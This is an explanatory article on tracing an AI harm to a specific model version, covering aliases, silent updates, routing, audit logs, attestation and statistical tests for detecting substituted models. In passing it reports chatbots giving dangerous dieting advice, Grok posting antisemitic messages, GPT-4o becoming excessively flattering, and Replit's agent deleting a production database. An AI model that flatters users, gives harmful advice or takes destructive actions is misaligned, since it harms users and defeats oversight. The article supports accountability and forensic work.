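# Attributing harms to a model version after later fine-tuning and safeguards

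## What attributing a harm to a model version involves

Attributing a harm to a version of an AI model means establishing that the harm happened because of that version, rather than an earlier or later version or the instructions and filters around it. This comes up in accident investigations, regulatory proceedings and lawsuits. It is harder for AI than for most products because providers change their systems often, and tend to change them again after a complaint.

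Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a support chatbot on its website. A software vendor supplies the chatbot, which it built on a language model, version A, trained by a third company, the developer. In June the vendor trains version A further on the chain's old customer-service conversations and releases the result, version B, under the same product name. Eight days later a customer asks whether she can take a cold remedy on top of her painkillers, and the chatbot says she can. Both products contain paracetamol. She takes full doses of both for several days and is admitted to hospital with liver damage. The chain alerts the vendor, which adds a filter that blocks replies about doses.

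| Date (invented) | Event | What answers customers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The chatbot opens | A, no filter |
| 2 June | The vendor turns A into B and switches over | B, no filter |
| 10 June | The customer gets the harmful advice | B, no filter |
| 17 June | The vendor adds the filter | B with filter |
| 8 July | An investigator starts work | B with filter |

The investigator can reach only the filtered system, which refuses the customer's question.

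Something similar happened to Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to people at risk of eating disorders. The version that researchers designed and tested could give only prewritten answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, which operated Tessa, added a feature in 2022 that generated new answers. In May 2023, Tessa recommended a daily calorie deficit to a woman who had asked how it supported people with eating disorders. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

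### The parts of the system that answers

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model continues a text. Each fixed set of weights is one model version. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on fewer, more specialised examples. It changes the weights, so fine-tuning version A produces a different version, B, even though most of what B can do comes from A. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

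A model's weights are served together with other components. A system prompt is text that the company running the product supplies by default, such as an instruction to be brief and to answer as the pharmacy's assistant. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts system prompts among the causes that can produce whole classes of incidents. A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks the user's message or the reply and can block it. A router decides which of several models or servers handles a request, so two customers who type the same question in the same minute may reach different models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) adds that retrieved documents, tools, serving software and hardware can also alter behaviour. The weights and all these components make up the served system,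 which is what a customer talks to.

These parts often belong to different companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. Each can generally see only the components it manages. In the invented case, the developer knows how it trained A and the vendor knows what it did to A, but the pharmacy chain may know neither.

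Sampling makes a model's replies vary. The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights assign a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the reply, so the same question may get a warning on one attempt and a go-ahead on another. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. At temperature 0, it always picks that token.

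Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that even setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's replies repeatable in practice. The main reason, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic. A different batch size changes the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. In Thinking Machines' own test, reported in msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large open model gave 80 different outputs. Some providers have also removed the temperature setting. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

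A model can give different replies to the same input, so one transcript shows only one possible reply. A more useful measure is the harmful-reply rate, which is the share of repeated runs on the same input that give a reply judged harmful.

### What a model's name refers to

A snapshot is an identifier meant to refer to one fixed model version. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The name of the pharmacy's chatbot is an alias that pointed to A in May and B in July.

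Some commercial model names also point to different models over time, while others refer to fixed weights, and the form of a name is a poor guide to which kind it is. OpenAI changed the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a log that records only that name and no date could refer to any of several models. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot with fixed weights. Even when the weights are fixed, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to OpenAI models over two months in 2026 and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the serving configuration.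 Even the steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different codes. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so this does not show that any weights changed, but it does show that the serving configuration can change under a dated name.

Vendors announce some of these changes. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, kept both names, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent update" only for a change that no public disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. If the vendor told nobody about its 2 June switch from A to B, that switch was a silent update. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that replaying an incident would require the same snapshot. Setting the temperature to 0 can reduce variation within one snapshot, but it cannot guarantee that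 the vendor will still be serving that snapshot next month.

Developers also retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A model suspected of hurting someone is an obvious candidate for faster retirement.

### Four questions

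"Was it version B's fault?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Which served system produced the reply?
2. Did that system make the harm more likely than a stated alternative would have?
3. Which change gave the system this behaviour?
4. Who is answerable for the result?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, similarly ask investigators to reconstruct what the system did, why, and who or what is responsible. The comparison with an alternative version is best kept separate from the "why", because an investigator with access to both versions can run them side by side and count how often each produces the harm without understanding the cause.

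In the pharmacy case, suppose the vendor's logs record that B answered on 10 June with no filter. That alone proves little against B, since A might have given the same advice just as often. Even if B gives the advice more often than A in tests, the origin of the behaviour is still uncertain. A's weights might already have contained the false information that the cold remedy was free of paracetamol, but A nearly always referred questions about doses to a pharmacist. Fine-tuning on conversations in which staff answered directly could then have removed that tendency. In that case, the developer's training introduced the error and the vendor's fine-tuning let it reach customers. The pharmacy chain might be the party held responsible, although it trained neither version, if it offered the chatbot as a source of medical advice without checking it.

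The same distinction arises in real cases. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages after an update that was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions and observing what changed, and traced the posts to a few lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that is right, the update changed the served system but not the model version. But xAI was investigating itself, and its ablations are evidence only that the lines mattered to a system with Grok's weights. A different model given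 the same lines might have declined to write the posts.

The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering was a change to the model itself. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains. On the Sunday night, according to the account that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI also changed the system prompt to limit the damage. Within four days, the name GPT-4o covered the old model, the new model, and the new model with a patched prompt. OpenAI knew which update was at fault but could only guess at the reason. Ezell and colleagues cite its suggestion that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. Neumann and Singh expect this to be common because components interact, and sometimes the fault lies in their combination. In such cases, no single change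 is responsible.

In the Tessa case, the parties disputed who was answerable. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the generative feature and that it would have refused it, while the head of Cass said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. They also did not agree that the new feature explained every complaint. Cass attributed an earlier one, from October 2022, to Tessa's prewritten text, but the psychologist who had helped lead the original team denied that her team had written that text.

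How well investigators can answer these questions depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators who hold the weights and training data, those who hold only the deployed product's logs and prompts, and those who see only inputs and outputs. The last group must reason from the system's behaviour, so they can be less confident in their conclusions. The pharmacy's investigator is in this group and can observe only a system that did not exist on 10 June.

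### Compared with what?

A claim that a model version caused a harm is a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. The claim is unclear until someone specifies the alternative. The pharmacy case has three natural alternatives, which can give three different answers.

Comparing B with version A shows whether the June fine-tuning made things worse. If A gives the advice as often as B, the fine-tuning did not, but the chatbot may still have caused the injury. Comparing B with and without the filter of 17 June shows whether a safeguard that the vendor could evidently build would have stopped the reply. If so, that finding concerns the missing filter and might be equally true of A. B can also be compared with no AI at all, where the customer reads the leaflet, asks at the counter, or takes both products without asking anyone. If most customers would have asked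 at the counter, the chatbot looks much worse than the comparison with A suggests. If most would have taken both products anyway, the chatbot added little to the risk.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, build the comparison into the definition of the claim. They rebuild reported incidents involving AI agents (models that act through software tools) in two copies that differ only in the cause that the report blames. With *h* for the harm and *H* for the blamed cause, the effect for a given model is

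τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of merely observing it. The control is necessary because the task alone can produce harm, and that harm should not count towards the blamed cause. One of their cases is the coding agent of the company Replit, which deleted a customer's production database in July 2025; the report blamed a database that development work shared with the live site. In the rebuilt version, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. With a temporary database in its place, none of 15 sessions lost any.

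Wang and colleagues tested five current models on all the incidents. Depending on the model, agents repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in no more than 1% once the blamed cause was removed. The difference between models was smaller, with the worst model making the mistake less than twice as often as the best. Blaming the shared database requires comparing sessions with and without that cause, while calling one model worse than another requires comparing models, and the evidence here is much stronger for the first claim. Neither comparison covers the agent that Replit was running in 2025, because the experiments used current models.

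A difference in rates also describes many runs, not the single run behind the customer's complaint. The relevant quantity for her is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that it did occur. If A occasionally gives the same bad advice, this particular injury could still have happened with A, even if B raised the risk.

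### A harmful reply and a harm to a person

Pharmacists can read the chatbot's reply and judge it dangerous, but that does not establish that it injured anyone. The OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, reserves "AI incident" for events that directly or indirectly lead to actual harm, such as injury to health or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an "AI hazard". If the customer had ignored the same advice, the event would have been only a hazard.

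In the Tessa case, whether the advice was harmful depended on who read it. Sharon Maxwell, who took the screenshots, told Michigan Public that the advice might sound benign to a general listener, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. Her screenshots are good evidence that the reply was harmful for its intended audience, but not that it hurt a particular patient.

Reporting schemes have started to separate these things. The draft incident form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate fields for the model version, the actual use, the type of harm and the suspected contributing factors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, sorts them by where the harm first arose: in the system's own output, in the way people used or encountered the system, or in wider systems such as labour markets. Under its rules, the pharmacy case belongs to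 the first group because a wrong output harmed the person it concerned. A harm that exists only in aggregate belongs to the third, and there may be no single reply to test.

In the customer's case, the missing evidence lies outside the model. The investigator needs to know whether she read the reply before taking the tablets, how many she took and for how long, whether she drank heavily or had an existing liver condition, and what she would have done without an answer. Another customer could have received the same reply, taken one dose of each product and come to no harm. Testing B on that question would give the same rate of harmful replies for both customers.

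## Records that show which version answered

Before anyone can test whether version B made the difference, they have to show that B produced the reply of 10 June, and which prompt and filters were in use. The customer's transcript can't show this because it contains only her question, the answer and the chatbot's name, which was the same for A and B. The evidence has to come from records the companies made when they served the reply.

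### What the record must hold

A record is sufficient if it identifies every part of the served system that could have changed the reply.

| Item | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether A or B answered under the shared product name |
| System-prompt version | Whether the model had an instruction to refer dose questions to a pharmacist |
| Filter version and verdict | Whether a filter was running, and whether it passed, altered or blocked the reply |
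| Routing decision | Whether the selected model wrote the reply or the system passed the message to another one |
| Sampling settings | Whether an unusual setting, such as a high temperature, made a rare reply more likely |
| Tool and retrieval state | Whether the error came from the model or from a document it had looked up, such as an old product page |
| Memory | Whether notes from the customer's earlier chats shaped the answer |
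| Host and serving code | Whether the same weights ran at lower numerical precision or behind a host's own filter |
| Time | Which entry in a changelog applied, and how the logs of different companies line up |

A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. If a single number in the weights changes, the hash changes, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. A hash therefore still identifies the original weights after a provider moves the model's name to a different model.

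No single company is likely to hold all of this. In the pharmacy case, the vendor would know the weights and the system prompt, the chain might store the conversation, and a hosting company might know which server ran the model and at what numerical precision. If a request number travels with the message, an investigator can use it to match the three companies' logs.

Filters need their own version number because they can change much faster than weights. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates its commercial filters separately from the models they protect. When analysts learn of a new attack, they first release a text-matching rule, which needs no training, and later retrain the filter's own model. Swanda, Chang and colleagues warn that a retrained filter may start to block inputs it used to let through.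 Cisco keeps each filter version unchanged after release and can go back to an earlier one, so an investigator who knew the version number could in principle run the filter as it was. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found in Anthropic's documentation that the company redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A log that held only the weights hash would not show this change.

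Records also need separate fields for the model name that a customer's software requests and the model that answers. Google announced in its changelog of 8 October 2026 that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now go to `gemini-3.8-flash`. According to Facchini, Google did not disclose the redirect in the model's response, so a log of requests would still show the old name.

A missing field also limited what Facchini could conclude. In September 2025 and again a year later, he asked OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, with 5,400 calls each time. The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the pattern of the nine effects he compared, including this one, changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). Five weeks after the second round, the figure was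 0.38, so the model looked stable over the shorter period. The 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, so Facchini can say that behaviour under that name changed, but not whether OpenAI altered the weights, the filters or the serving software.

Using a fixed model name helps show which version answered. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats a moving alias as a defect in software that calls language models, and advises developers to store a fixed identifier with each run's other data. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) pins dated OpenAI snapshots, but gives only access dates for Claude Opus 4.7 because Anthropic's name for it has no date, and warns that the model may drift. That name is fixed, like `claude-sonnet-4-6`, but the access dates still help to trace changes to the filters.

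### What outsiders can check

The Silent Updates Scorecard, by Abraham and Bucknall, measures how much of this information is public. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run models for others. One author answered 29 questions about each of the nine companies, using public documentation and ordinary access to their APIs, through which software sends requests to a model. Four separate questions covered the hosts. The other author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores. They consulted many of the companies' documents in May 2026.

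| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to check that the API serves the evaluated system | 0 of 9 |
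| The snapshot behind the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row counts only the companies with both an API and a comparable chatbot.

The zeros are the most reliable part of the Scorecard, because Abraham and Bucknall searched archived pages, software references and appendices for counterexamples before accepting each one. The other counts depend more on one person's judgement, since the second author audited the evidence but did not score the companies again. All the counts describe public disclosure, so a provider that scores zero may still have complete internal logs. An investigator could obtain those logs from the provider, but a customer could not look them up.

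Although OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 is forty pages long, it doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its results. The report gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic earned the only partial credit because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they may describe a system that no customer ever used.

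A log that records only the alias `deepseek-chat` doesn't identify which version answered, because the alias covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. With a reliable date, an investigator could use the release notes to narrow the ten candidates to one, provided that DeepSeek had listed every change. DeepSeek also upgraded `deepseek-chat` and a second alias, `deepseek-coder`, to the same model, so two names that look like different products could refer to one model.

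The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b`, but Groq, which also hosts it, does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An investigator who assumed that nobody could use the model after Anthropic retired it could wrongly rule it out as the source of a harm during those months.

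A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (ICML 2026), reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None met its full standard for a chain of custody, which is a link that outsiders can check between a published evaluation and the system that answered a user. Public documentation did not consistently name the version evaluated, show through the API which version was running, or explain which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

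That audit also ran four small probes of live systems. One examined replies that redirect the user for safety reasons without refusing, one compared services offering DeepSeek V3, one compared languages within a single deployment, and one repeated a test with deterministic settings over 30 days. They showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. So if one customer complains in English and another in Spanish, a difference between the replies they received is weak evidence of an update. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* doesn't attribute the variations to particular causes, because no public information links the deployed systems to known versions.

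Neither audit found a provider in its sample that publishes a complete record linking what it evaluated to what it serves. Both rely on public documentation, so they show little about how well providers keep records internally.

Outsiders could instead try to infer the version from a model's outputs, but contracts may restrict this. Six of the nine companies in the Scorecard either forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

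### When another model takes over mid-conversation

A user may pick one model and get a reply from another, because a filter or router can redirect a single message. Records therefore need to identify the model that produced each reply, and sometimes each part of a reply.

OpenAI began testing such a router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that conversations on sensitive and emotional topics may switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The switch is temporary and applies message by message. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that users would otherwise have no obvious sign of the change. Someone who chose GPT-4o and received a harmful reply during a distressing conversation could therefore name the wrong model in good faith. Asking ChatGPT afterwards might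 not help, because it might name the model handling the new question.

The models behind the router were changing too. On 3 October 2025, days after Turley's statement, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that replies falling short of the company's standards dropped by 65% to 80% after the update. If that is right, the same conversation carried quite different risks on 2 October and 4 October. An investigator would need to know both where the router sent each message and which version of the default model was live.

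Screenshots became less informative about which model answered when OpenAI simplified ChatGPT's menu. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* reports that paying users now saw the modes Instant, Thinking and Pro instead of names such as 5.4, 4o and o3. ChatGPT increasingly picks the model itself, partly based on how complex the question is. The older models remained available in the settings, where users could also turn off automatic switching.

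Anthropic's API provides a better record, although developers have to read the right field. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the arrangement, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Small filter models called classifiers check each Fable 5 request for risky content in areas such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the API can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, if the developer has turned on this fallback for that request. If the block comes partway through a reply, the user keeps the text so far and Opus 4.8 continues from there, so the reply contains text from both models.

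The API's response has three places where a developer might look for the model's name:

- The `model` field names the model that finally answered. After a switch partway through, it doesn't name the model that wrote the opening.
- A fallback marker shows where one model gave way to another. It is missing when a later message goes straight to Opus 4.8 because an earlier one had already switched.
- The field `usage.iterations` lists every attempt with its model. Bricken and colleagues recommend this one because it also covers the cases that the marker misses.

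A developer who logs only the requested model will attribute Opus 4.8's replies to Fable 5. One log entry per session isn't enough either, because if several agents work together and one hits a block, only that agent changes model.

In Anthropic's consumer apps, the switch is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the apps notify the user and label the reply. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. This is another reason to record memory and retrieved documents. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged biology requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. One conversation could therefore contain replies from three models.

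The routing rules also change. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives Opus 5 as the destination. A log entry that reads "Fable 5, blocked, fallback used" could refer to either model unless it also named the one that answered.

### Hashes, identifiers and attestation

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available through its API. An evaluator who notes the hash can later request the identical package. If the pharmacy's vendor had done the same, its log for 10 June would contain B's hash, and the investigator could request B without the filter that the vendor added on 17 June.

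Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's hashes as proof that providers can record which version answered, and infer that those who don't have chosen not to. Their argument is persuasive for the weights. It is less clearly so for a large provider whose router, filters and servers change independently, because a hash of one package doesn't cover anything outside it. Customers also have to trust that Replicate ran the package whose hash it reported.

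*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier that would accompany an AI system's interactions with people and services. Each identifier would refer to one instance, roughly a single chat session, and would combine a code for the system with a code for the session. It would come with information such as safety documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The system code should change whenever the underlying model does. A fine-tuned model would get a new code with a link back to the original, so in the pharmacy case B's identifier would show that B came from A.

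Routing within a conversation complicates this because one session can include several models. Chan and colleagues mention that finer identifiers, such as one for a stretch of time within a session, may become desirable. Supply chains are another difficulty. If the vendor builds on the developer's model and the pharmacy chain puts the result on its website, each company has to pass the identifier along for it to reach the customer.

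An identifier is also useful only if it is hard to fake. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections address, or forge one in another company's name, which digital signatures address. An attacker could also attach a genuine identifier to a different system. To address this, they suggest binding the identifier cryptographically to each output, as some standards already do for the origin of images. These measures don't ensure that the information attached to an identifier is correct. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original safety report, at least up to April 2024, so even a secure identifier could have linked to a report on an older model. Chan and colleagues advise against using identifiers as the only evidence in an investigation, partly because a stolen one could implicate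 an innocent user.

Attested serving would deal with a different weakness, which is that the provider's own server reports what it ran. It relies on processors with a protected area that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to alter. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving code that it evaluated.
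2. The processor computes hashes of what it actually loads.
3. It signs them, together with the reply and a random number from the user, with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
4. The user or an auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The random number prevents the provider from presenting an old signature as a new one. If everything matches, the user has evidence beyond the provider's word that the evaluated system wrote that reply, but must still trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. The protected area must also include every component that can change the reply. If the router runs outside it, the message may go to another model before attestation begins. Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism at any of the nine companies that lets an outsider confirm that the served system matches the evaluated one.

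### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A full record of the pharmacy conversation would include the customer's medication, anything the chatbot had stored about her, and perhaps her account details. The fields that identify the version contain none of this, so a company could keep them for years and delete the conversation much sooner, unless the customer reports a harm or asks the company to preserve it. Once the conversation is deleted, though, nobody can rerun its inputs.

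Identifiers carry privacy risks even without a name attached. Chan and colleagues point out that timestamps and activity details can reveal who a user is, and that a database linking identifiers to accounts could leak or be obtained by an overreaching government. They suggest selective disclosure, under which a regulator might see a user's identity while a website sees only the system's safety record. Anyone who receives the information can still pass it on. They recommend limited trials in high-stakes settings, such as large financial transactions, and would still let systems without identifiers use services.

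Cost is a weaker objection to recording versions than to preserving them. Hashes and version numbers take up little space, and Anthropic's API already returns the model used for each attempt along with the token counts used for billing. Keeping old weights, filters and serving software in working order is much more expensive. Some providers accept part of that expense. Facchini reports that Anthropic's documentation commits it to preserving model weights for as long as the company exists, although the company can change this policy. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure because it would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes quietly. The wish to avoid scrutiny is the least acceptable of these reasons for leaving a customer unable to find out which version answered her.

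Providers can reasonably withhold model weights or the text of a system prompt as trade secrets, but not the hashes of either. A competitor has no practical way to reconstruct a large weights file from its hash. Someone could guess the text of a short prompt and check whether its hash matches, but the provider can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the prompt before hashing it. An investigator who receives the prompt and the string in confidence can then confirm that they match the public record. Detailed filter verdicts may be worth keeping confidential too, because attackers could use them to look for gaps. Providers can still disclose some information without publishing the filter's rules. Anthropic's API, for example, tells developers the broad category of a block, such as hacking or biology.

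The same technique can protect a log from later editing. If the vendor had deposited a hash of each day's log with an independent body, any change to the 10 June entry after the complaint would have made the log stop matching its hash. The body would not have needed to read any conversations. But the hash would not have shown whether the vendor had left an entry out when it wrote the log.

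## Identifying a version from its behaviour

Sometimes nobody kept records of which version was running, or the only records come from a company with a stake in the matter. For example, the vendor's log might list version A as still in use on 10 June, and the customer's lawyer might doubt it. The system's behaviour is then the main evidence left. Two models with different weights assign slightly different probabilities to the next word, so an investigator can often tell them apart given enough replies.

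The investigator needs replies from a reference version, whose identity she knows, and from an endpoint, the address that software sends requests to. Any model could be running behind it. She then tests whether both sets of replies come from the same probability distribution. Looking for identical replies won't work, even at temperature 0. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at that setting to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

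### Model Equality Testing

Much of the later work builds on a procedure that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out for this problem:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect several replies to each prompt from both sources, with the same settings. They used about ten per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.
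3. Score how alike each pair of replies to the same prompt is. The scoring function is called a kernel. Theirs counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.
4. Combine the scores into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

If *y* and *y′* are two replies from the reference, *z* and *z′* are two from the endpoint, *k* is the kernel and E is an average over pairs, then

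MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

The first two terms measure how alike the replies are within each source, and the last measures how alike they are across the two. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

Suppose the reference replies "Ask your pharmacist first" and "Ask your doctor first", the endpoint replies "Yes that is fine" and "Yes that is safe", and each word is one token. The two replies from each source match in three positions, and replies from different sources match in none, so the estimated distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 0 = 6. For the permutation test, the investigator pools the four replies and splits them into two pairs. The other two splits each put one "Ask" reply and one "Yes" reply in each pair, which gives a distance of 0 + 0 − 2 × 1.5 = −3. The real split has the largest distance, but with only three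 possible splits, this would happen by chance one time in three. With 250 replies from each source, there are far more possible splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with watermarked outputs and on quantised models, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, though power was much lower for the mildest quantisation. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An investigator comparing A with B would therefore not have to guess which topics the June fine-tuning had affected.

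In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published, and 11 failed, meaning their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about what the same providers serve now. They also don't show why an endpoint differed, since quantisation, a hidden system prompt or a mistake in the serving code could each produce a failure.

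### What text alone misses

Later work found that comparing text is less reliable than the 2024 results suggested. Cai and colleagues tested whether a customer could detect that a provider had secretly replaced a model with a quantised copy. A type of classifier that had distinguished between different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work was about 50% accurate here, no better than guessing. Benchmarks were little help either, because Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself yielded a family name at best, and a line in the system prompt could usually change the answer.

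Model Equality Testing also did badly on the smaller quantised models, with power below 20% and often near the 5% false-alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with the figures from Gao and colleagues, since both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token replies. An investigator should therefore measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on a pass.

Detection is harder still when replies come from a mixture of versions. When a fifth came from the quantised copy and the rest from the original, the test did no better than chance, even on the larger models. Faults can produce such a mixture. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a harmful reply came from the affected 16%, a test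 of the whole endpoint could easily miss the difference.

Some cheap resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. It found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a small set of prepared questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

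A matching fingerprint gave little assurance that a reseller's service would perform like the official one. LLMmap matched the model at all three resellers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as advertised, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% through Google's own API. Either the fingerprint was wrong or something else in the served system had made the answers worse, and a patient who asked a medical question would be affected the same way in both cases.

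To estimate error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute model:

| Method | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At these rates, if half of all endpoints ran a substitute, about one in six of those that passed Model Equality Testing would be running one. The rates come from repeated tests of only six endpoints, so they may be quite different for others. LLMmap also needs the true model, or something close to it, in its database. A private fine-tune such as version B wouldn't be there unless the vendor supplied it.

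### Probabilities and near-ties

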